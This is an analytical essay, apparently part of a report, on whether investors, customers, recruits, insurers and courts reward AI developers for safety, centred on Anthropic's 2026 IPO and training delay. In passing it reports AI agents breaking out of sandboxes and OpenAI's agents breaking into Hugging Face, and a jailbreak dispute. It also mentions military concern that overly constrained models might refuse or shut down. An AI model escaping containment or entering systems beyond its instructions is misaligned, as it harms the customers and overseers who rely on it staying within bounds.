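Anthropic is the first major frontier developer to list its shares on its own, so its prospectus is unusually direct evidence of how such a company explains safety to investors. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft in September. About 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body covered risks, while 48 covered the business itself. The risk section had grown to about 94 pages when the company published the prospectus on 26 October.

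Anthropic wrote that safe AI was a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it", but it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that it competes with computing power and expensive researchers for the same limited funds. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Anthropic had separately reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July.

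In the published version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported a further warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals. Lawyers write this part of a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so it lists many costs that may never arise. Still, Anthropic did not give investors any estimate of what they would gain from its caution, even though it had a strong interest in selling its shares.

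Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends on new models, because these lead customers to use Anthropic's products more, and that a leading developer has to keep releasing them without long gaps. thezvi finds a sharper conflict in the plan to use AI to build better AI. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, a process whose speed Amodei wants to limit.

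Investors had become used to extraordinary growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which thezvi calls "not good growth" by the company's own standards. Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on it before the company listed, fell by about 4 percent on the news. thezvi also puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and some of these contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage". A developer with such contracts still pays for idle chips if it slows down. Anthropic's cash protects it from investors for now, but it will eventually need to earn or raise much more.

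Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company sold about 980 million at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, and raised about $81 billion in the largest listing on record, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Its prospectus, which had been public for more than three weeks by then, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a model for safety. So investors were willing to fund a company that accepted some delay. The sale does not show whether they paid more because of it or would have paid even more without it.

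### The delay of 30 November 2026

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reported that the rise added around $190 billion to Anthropic's market value. The rise does not by itself show that investors rewarded Anthropic for slowing down.

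Economists usually test such a claim with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on the day without the news and subtract that from how it did move:

abnormal return = actual return − (usual drift + sensitivity × market return)

The drift is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. The sensitivity measures how strongly the share responds when the market rises or falls. If the market gains 1 percent and a share with no drift and a sensitivity of 1.5 gains 4 percent, its abnormal return is 2.5 percent. Researchers estimate both numbers from a long stretch of ordinary trading before the event, often 100 days or more. They also measure how much the share's return varies on days without special news, because a volatile company can have an abnormal return of 2.5 percent on an ordinary day.

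Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, and its share price had swung widely. The shares reached $115.10 on the first day and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On 27 November, the last trading day before Amodei's essay, they rose by about 11 percent. (This is calculated from that day's closing price of $91.88 and the gain over the five sessions to 3 December, reported in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026).) A rise of 15.9 percent is large even compared with those moves, but six such volatile days are too few to establish how much the shares move on an ordinary day.

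The effect a study would need to detect is also small. If a six-week delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors required a return of 10 percent a year, the shares would lose about 1.2 percent of their value, or $14 billion. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival in the meantime. But if the whole $190 billion was a reward for the delay, investors must have thought the added safety was worth over $200 billion to shareholders, which is hard to believe when the pause might last only six weeks.

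An event study also requires the event to be news. The prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that this was the same delay, first described to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership. That is probably right, because both accounts describe a recent decision about the next frontier model, made at least partly to secure its weights, and six weeks fits "more than a month." However, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and he supplied the dates, so the match is an inference. If it is correct, investors had known about the delay for five weeks and had taken it into account when they paid $83 a share.

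Some of what Amodei announced does seem to have been new. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Moving these skilled people and waiting 14 days before using new models to build their successors are real sacrifices. But investors had reasons to think the whole package would do little harm to the business. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell. Its smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes.

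Several other pieces of news could have moved the price on 30 November:

- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that follow the indexes had to buy the shares.
- The investment bank Baird began covering the company, recommended the shares and set a target price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.
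- Investors were excited about Anthropic's research on breaking encryption, the subject of rumours over the weekend.
- Some speculated that revenue in November had beaten expectations, and an analyst at GF Securities predicted further strong growth.

The timing casts some doubt on the delay as the main cause. The shares opened at $96.71, 5.3 percent above their previous close, and about two thirds of the day's rise came after that, although Amodei's essay was already public by mid-morning. Purchases by index funds, which have to match the index at the close, would explain a late rise better, though investors could also have taken several hours to digest the essay. About 377 million shares changed hands, more than a third of the number Anthropic sold at its listing. Joining an index does not always lift a share, however. SpaceX fell by nearly 7 percent on the day in July that it joined a different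 index, the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The shares kept rising for the rest of the week and reached $126 on 4 December. Part of this was a recovery from the previous week's fall. Over the first four days, Anthropic gained 31.7 percent while the Nasdaq 100 gained 3.3 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026). Even if Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, that leaves about 25 percentage points for company news to explain. The article attributes the gain to the encryption research and favourable analyst coverage, and does not credit the delay. According to UA.News, Baird's reasons concerned AI adoption and spending in 2027.

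A second German article, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), does credit the delay, claiming that investors took it as a sign of strength. A third, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggests that a company which puts safety before speed may be better placed with regulators, but adds that nobody can tell from outside which factor was decisive. The regulatory explanation is plausible. Investors may have seen a lower risk of a harsh law (*q*·*L* in the earlier formula for joining a coalition) rather than a premium from customers. But on 4 December the shares rose again for a reason unrelated to safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, and Anthropic reached a record high while Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell.

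The case also doesn't show that investors punish caution only lightly, because purchases by index funds and excitement about encryption could have hidden a loss of several percent. A longer trading record makes it easier to tell whether a price change is abnormal, but the reason for the change can remain unclear. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after an advertisement showed its chatbot, Bard, making a factual mistake. Its shares had traded for almost two decades, so the fall was clearly abnormal. Investors may have feared unreliable AI, which would give companies a reason to be cautious, or they may have feared that Google was losing the race to Microsoft, which would give companies a reason to move faster.

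### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Shareholders who dislike a company's safety spending can normally elect new directors, or sell their shares until the price is low enough for someone else to buy control. Anthropic has taken away much of this power. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these duties may conflict with financial performance and reduce the value of its shares.

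Public benefit corporation status alone gives less protection than it may seem to. Directors of an ordinary company can also spend money on safety if they reasonably believe it serves the company in the long run. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to strike the required balance.

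The division of votes matters more. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, each share sold to the public has one vote, but a single special share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, has 50.1 percent of the total vote on most matters. On those matters the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, so no hostile buyer can take over and no shareholder proposal can pass without their support.

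The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. In principle, the trustees could appoint directors who would defend an expensive delay, or replace directors who refused one. thezvi is sceptical, because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The Trust would gain influence if the founders left. If, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

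These arrangements let the founders delay or release a model against shareholders' wishes. The founders would outvote all other shareholders, including a diversified fund that feared economy-wide harm.

Investors could demand a lower price for shares with so little power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some of them to do so. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for a fall than a rise. The successful listing suggests that any discount was tolerable, but investors may have accepted the terms because they badly wanted a share in a fast-growing AI company.

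Voting control also cannot fully protect the founders from a falling share price. Employees hold shares and may leave if the shares lose value. Anthropic may have to sell more shares to pay for computing power, and the lower the price, the more each sale dilutes existing owners. So the structure can protect the company from a quick investor revolt over one delay, but probably not from the effects of falling behind for years.

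### Would investors pay for membership?

Amodei described Anthropic's new steps as voluntary and unilateral, so any reward from investors for the November delay was for the company's own conduct, not for joining a coalition. A rival could earn the same reward by behaving the same way without joining one.

The White House Accord is a better test case for a club benefit, because its signatories include companies with long trading records. A researcher could compare the abnormal returns of Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia around 29 September with those of Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. The test would still be weak. An auditor and a board committee cost these companies almost nothing relative to their size, so share prices might barely move even if investors priced the commitments correctly. The companies are also financially linked, since Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others, and Alphabet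 and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, which did sign. Investors may also have expected the Accord before 29 September.

A pacing agreement should matter more to shareholders. Companies that delay together mostly just postpone their profits, but a company that delays alone may also lose customers. Investors could therefore be more patient with a coalition than with a lone volunteer, even if they place no value on the coalition's label. In the earlier terms, membership would reduce the cost of compliance, *c*, without adding to the members-only benefit, *b*. This fits thezvi's reading of the prospectus. He concludes that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators by itself but wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry.

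OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay, so some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares that afternoon because they expected its closest rival to slow down too. A rise for that reason would be evidence that investors like coordination, but not necessarily because it improves safety. Rivals who slow down together can also spend less on computing power and charge customers more, and the share price would rise whether investors expected this or fewer accidents.

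## Do customers and employees reward companies for safety?

Customers can reward a careful company by paying more for its product or by choosing it over an equally priced rival. This reward is the premium *r* in the formula for joining a coalition. Recruits can reward the company by accepting its job offer, perhaps for less than a rival would pay, which lowers its costs. Both groups must first find out which company is careful, and then care enough to take the trouble to switch.

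### What consumers say they would pay for

Subscribers to an AI assistant see its answers, its price and any news coverage. Switching to another costs little money, since most assistants have a free version and subscriptions are monthly, but the user leaves behind saved preferences and past conversations. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried more than one, and about 43 percent used different assistants for different kinds of task.

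Zou also asked each person to choose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans varied at random in price and in three features: whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. One can then put a dollar value on a feature by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of the price:

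value of a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one dollar off the monthly price

A promise that no human would read their conversations made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while an extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely. The promise was therefore worth $11.20 a month to users, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Users valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month and a plan that did not train models on their conversations at $2.97.

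People did much less to protect their privacy outside the experiment. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance seems to be part of the reason, since about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, and those who knew took more steps to protect themselves. Zou's dollar values also leave out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so they describe trade-offs only among people willing to take one.

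People sometimes do pay for data protection when the money is real. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people an online shopping task with an optional AI assistant. Using the assistant earned them more, but in most versions of the task their data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal later. Afterwards they bid for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A random draw set the label's price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought it at that price, so nobody gained by understating what it was worth to them. On average, participants bid more than they stood to save.

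This is more encouraging for certified AI than the earlier field experiments that Erlei and colleagues cite, in which many consumers refused to pay even slightly more for privacy. But the label in Erlei and colleagues' own experiment was perfectly reliable and protected the buyer. A certificate against catastrophic misuse would be less reliable and would mainly protect other people.

The experiment also tested how people respond to vague dangers. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, much the same as in a comparison group that faced an equal financial risk without a leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more of them. The danger from frontier models is even vaguer, so publicity about it might drive some people away from AI altogether rather than towards the safest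 company.

If customers reward safety, they may do so by being more willing to buy rather than by paying higher prices. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examines what people would pay for AI agents that handle everyday tasks. With each step up in trust, the odds that a person would pay a monthly fee were 1.52 times as high. If 50 people in 100 would pay at one level of trust, about 60 would pay at the next. Trust had no clear relation to the size of the fee. The study measured trust in AI generally, so the result may not apply to a choice between two developers.

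None of these experiments offered people a model that was less able to help build a biological weapon. Such a model would mostly protect people other than the subscriber, who might reasonably leave someone else to pay for it. In early 2026, however, many consumers reacted to a dispute about harm to other people.

### The Defense Department dispute

Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It lost its contract with the Department over this on Friday 27 February 2026, and OpenAI announced a deal to replace it within hours (Fortune, 2026). The deal was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI agreed that the Department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that its deal also excluded mass surveillance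 and direct control of autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

A dissatisfied customer would normally just buy elsewhere, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, while President Trump banned its products across the government. The courts then split, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both the ban and the order to contractors, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

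Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government may still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

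For consumers, the dispute was a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing while much else stays the same. Claude and ChatGPT worked as well on Saturday as on Friday, but many people had just learned where each company stood on limiting how customers may use a model. The dispute did not concern membership of a safety coalition or how carefully either company tests its models.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites figures from Sensor Tower, an app-data company. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by only 9 percent, so a general surge of interest in AI cannot explain most of Claude's gain. The number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT nearly quadrupled that Saturday, and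 over the four days to 3 March it averaged three times the previous month's level. Claude topped Apple's US app chart, and Anthropic told Fortune that more than a million people a day were signing up.

These percentages make the boycott sound larger than it was. Few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a small share of its users. ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2 percent below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. It first entered the top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements that drew attention to OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*. Some of the people who downloaded Claude two weeks later may have done so because they disliked ads.

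ChatGPT regained first place in March, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. Claude's gain in paying customers lasted longer. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers. The number of paying Claude customers and the revenue from them grew by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, and kept growing after the March spike in sign-ups. But ChatGPT was still better at keeping new users. Better products could also explain much of Claude's growth.

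In June the government ordered Anthropic to shut down two models over a disputed jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The Next Web wrote that this clash had also helped Claude with consumers more than it had hurt. The card data end in mid-May, so they cannot confirm this. If it is true, publicity of almost any kind attracts customers, and Anthropic's principles explain less of the surge in March.

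The dispute did not give Anthropic a lasting lead in trust among people who did not use Claude. In Zou's survey nearly four months later, 41 percent of people who knew of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 54 percent for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini. Among Claude users, the figure was 76 percent, though people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to become users. Only 7 percent of respondents used Claude as their main assistant.

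New subscribers probably did not make up for what Anthropic lost. At $20 a month, about 830,000 of them would have to pay for a full year to match the $200 million contract, and many of the people who signed up in March presumably used the free version. The contract was also only part of the loss. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters, although it is suing over the designation and so has reason to give a high estimate.

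The backlash may have affected OpenAI's conduct more than its revenue. *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised its Pentagon deal within days. Consumers could pressure OpenAI because the dispute was public and easy to understand. They have nothing comparable to react to when a developer quietly shortens its safety tests.

The dispute also illustrates a commercial argument for coalitions. The Department could drop Anthropic easily because OpenAI was ready to take its place. If several leading developers had held to the same limits, the Department would have had fewer alternatives, and each developer would have lost less by refusing its terms.

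### What business customers ask for

Businesses can find out more about a developer than consumers can. A large buyer can question the developer's security staff, ask for an auditor's report and negotiate the contract. But switching is harder for them, because a company that has built its software around one model must adapt and retest that software to use another. The Defense Department had strong reasons to hurry, but it was apparently still removing Claude in September, seven months after the break. Employees often have no say in which model they use. In Zou's survey, 72 percent of Microsoft Copilot users with a paid plan had it through an employer or school.

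Business buyers mainly want protection for themselves. In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. Developers responded to such worries by promising not to train on business customers' data by default. Buyers also feared copyright lawsuits. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about two months. Advocates of voluntary safety hope for this pattern, in which one company offers a protection that buyers want and its rivals copy it.

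Customers have less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes than against harms that fall mainly on them, because each customer bears so little of a catastrophe's damage. Suppose a safer model would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. That is worth $10 million a year to society, but only $1,000 to a bank that would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage. If another developer offers better data security that lowers the bank's yearly chance of a $5 million leak by one percentage point, the bank gains $50,000 a year, so it would rationally pay far more for the data security. Even the $1,000 overstates the bank's incentive to buy the safer model, because it assumes that the bank's own purchase decides whether the developer makes the model safer.

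Buyers have a stronger interest in work on keeping AI agents under control than in work on preventing misuse by others. An agent that can break out of a sandbox might also delete a customer's files or enter systems that the customer told it to leave alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, any business that ran agents on its own computers had a selfish reason to ask whether those agents would stay within their instructions, but no such reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Demand from businesses is therefore more likely to improve containment and reliability than protection against misuse.

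Some buyers want fewer safeguards, in which case *r* is negative. The Defense Department is an extreme example. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. A security firm whose model refuses to analyse malicious code has a milder version of the same complaint. Both have good reason to want a model that does what they ask, so a developer with strict limits may lose legitimate customers as well as dangerous ones.

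The Department's designation also worried businesses that had no objection to Anthropic's limits. An Anthropic lawyer told a judge that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A financial services company had paused its negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's legal note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts and having their work disrupted.

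These customers were responding to the government's power over them, so their doubts are little evidence of how much businesses value safety. But they do show how one large buyer can make a safeguard more expensive for a company to keep by objecting to it. Customers who express doubts may still stay, however, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter.

### Recruits and the "race to the top"

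Recruits can often learn more about a developer's safety practices than customers can. They meet their future colleagues, many already know people at the company, and after joining they see whether it keeps its promises. Leaving can be costly, because developers pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It ended the practice after journalists exposed it.

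Amodei's "race to the top" relies on recruits to spread good practice. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which he calls X, and candidates with several offers choose Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He argues that a company in second place can do this, but that the leader has the most influence.

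This is Amodei's account of his own company's recruiting, and he names neither a practice nor a rival that copied it. By 2026, an offer from Anthropic also included shares in a fast-growing company that was about to go public, so candidates had good reason to join even if they did not care about its safety practices.

thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that rivals may be getting a false signal. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise X. If the candidate then tells other companies the same thing, they may overestimate how much X matters to recruits. thezvi thinks the effects are usually good all the same. Rivals would learn more from candidates' choices than from their explanations. Someone who turned down another $300,000 a year to join Anthropic would be stronger evidence that X matters than someone who took the highest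 offer and mentioned X afterwards.

thezvi's larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front of AI development to have the most influence on other developers' safety practices, which pushes its rivals to develop superintelligence faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. The disagreement depends on how much safer other developers become by copying Anthropic's practices and how much Anthropic's presence speeds them up, and Amodei doesn't measure either.

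When rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, they also reduce its advantage in hiring, much as a safety label is worth less once every company has it. This is good for safety, but Anthropic then needs another practice to stand out. Rivals also only have to do enough to satisfy candidates, who choose an employer before they can see how it works from the inside. A rival could, for example, announce a safety team without giving it any power to delay a release.

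Employees have sometimes changed companies' decisions, though not always in favour of caution. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it removed that restriction in February 2025. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Many of the employees also had a financial interest in his return, because the crisis had endangered a planned sale of their shares.

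Some people have changed jobs over safety. Former OpenAI leaders, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like his fit Amodei's theory because they give rivals a reason to improve. But they also take critics away from the companies that most need them. If the most safety-minded researchers gather at one developer, its rivals will have fewer people who would object to a dangerous release.

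Employees can also support another company's position without leaving their jobs. More than 30 people from across the industry filed a court brief backing Anthropic against the Defense Department, 9to5Mac reported, and many more signed the employees' letter in July. Such statements put little pressure on an employer unless it believes some signatories would resign.

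## Can insurance, liability, purchasing rules and legal benefits make joining pay?

Customers, recruits and investors have so far given AI developers only modest reasons to join a safety coalition. Insurers, courts and governments could give them more. An insurer can charge careful companies lower premiums, a court can order careless ones to pay damages, and a government can favour companies with safety commitments when it buys software or enforces the law. Some of these measures make joining more attractive, while others make it more expensive to join and then break the commitments.

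### Insurance that depends on safe practice

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the company, charge more for poor practice, refuse a claim if the company broke the policy's terms, or decline to insure it. The company pays for this through its premiums and passes some of the cost on to its customers.

Insurance also makes an accident cheaper for the company that causes it, so the company may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions add more caution than the cover removes. Sceptical legal scholars think this is rare, and that insurers mostly just offset the carelessness insurance creates, leaving customers no safer than they would be without it. They also point to insurers that charged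 too little to win business, or that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

The history of cyber insurance supports both sides. Insurers in the 2010s found cyberattacks hard to assess, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, draw a pessimistic lesson from the same market. Insurers can learn which precautions work against stolen passwords because these cause many claims, but nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes.

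Several start-ups now sell insurance for AI. Armilla tests a model before covering it and may reject uses such as medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Companies that pass an outside audit get a certificate they can show to customers and insurers. AIUC has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to attract business, but the insurers behind it lose money if certified agents cause expensive accidents. The standard is more useful to businesses that sell products built on agents than to a developer deciding whether to train its next model.

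The available policies are tiny compared with a frontier developer's potential liabilities. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist AI insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These insurers sell this cover, so they have reason to give high figures. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" at the scale the biggest companies want, and that they would gladly buy billions of dollars of it.

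Small policies also mean small discounts. Suppose good practice halves the yearly chance of a full $50 million claim, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The insurer saves $500,000 a year on average. Even if it passed on all of it, the discount would pay for only a twelfth of the $6 million that compliance costs the imaginary company in the earlier example. The discount would pay for compliance in full only if the policy covered at least $600 million.

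An insurer has more influence when it can refuse cover that a company needs. Trout notes that large customers rarely do business with a developer that lacks general liability and cyber insurance. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies, though mostly regardless of how safe it is. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, published optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further. It applies to any use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

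These exclusions are spreading but are not yet universal. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had filed. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) finds that many ordinary policies still cover AI losses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they exclude AI. A blanket exclusion gives developers no reward for joining a coalition, because it applies whether the developer is careful or careless. An insurer could create a reward by waiving the exclusion for businesses that use certified models, because those businesses would then ask developers for the certificate.

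Insurance still doesn't cover the largest risks. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover any one company for at most about $20 billion in total, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have little reason to check whether developers are preventing catastrophes that their policies will never pay for.

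Trout's remedy is a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Because members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, each would want the others inspected, and together they could fund safety research that none would pay for alone. The mutual would in effect be a coalition with a severe penalty for expulsion, because a developer without insurance would be breaking the law. But the requirement would need an act of Congress, so it cannot replace the missing market by itself.

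David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested a quicker way for insurance to strengthen the White House Accord. Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives from personal liability. Sacks argued that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem staff had reported internally under the Accord. Executives would then have more to lose from ignoring a warning, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing warnings down.

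### Liability and the industry's own standards

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance alone would not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, because insurance matters only to a company that might have to pay for that harm. In most cases, the obligation to pay would come from negligence law, which lets people sue a company that harmed them by failing to take reasonable care.

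Learned Hand, an American judge, gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Courts seldom have these numbers, least of all for AI, so they also look at what similar companies do. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how this can give a voluntary commitment legal force. Several companies adopt a practice to address a known risk, experts come to regard it as sensible, and it becomes common in the industry. A developer that causes harm without following the practice then has to explain why it didn't follow it.

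Liability helps with free riding because it also affects companies that never joined. If most developers test their models for help with cyberattacks, an outsider that skips the tests saves money but becomes easier to sue. This raises the outsider's costs without requiring the coalition to offer its members more.

A coalition cannot rely on a low common standard to protect its members from liability. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. Following industry practice still usually helps a company in court, so developers have some reason to agree on standards they all already meet. They also have a reason to word their promises vaguely, since plaintiffs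 can quote precise promises against them.

Existing lawsuits mostly concern harm to individuals. In some, families allege that chatbots encouraged suicides, and these plaintiffs can compare one company's safeguards with another's. The company's shareholders and insurers pay the compensation, and its customers pay part of it through higher prices. But courts are slow, and the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that a particular model made the attack possible.

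Liability also gives developers too little reason to prevent harms larger than their assets. Suppose a developer with $150 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $1.5 trillion, and a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of it from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. The precaution is worth $1.5 billion a year to society but only $150 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $500 million a year, a developer that cares only about profit will not take it.

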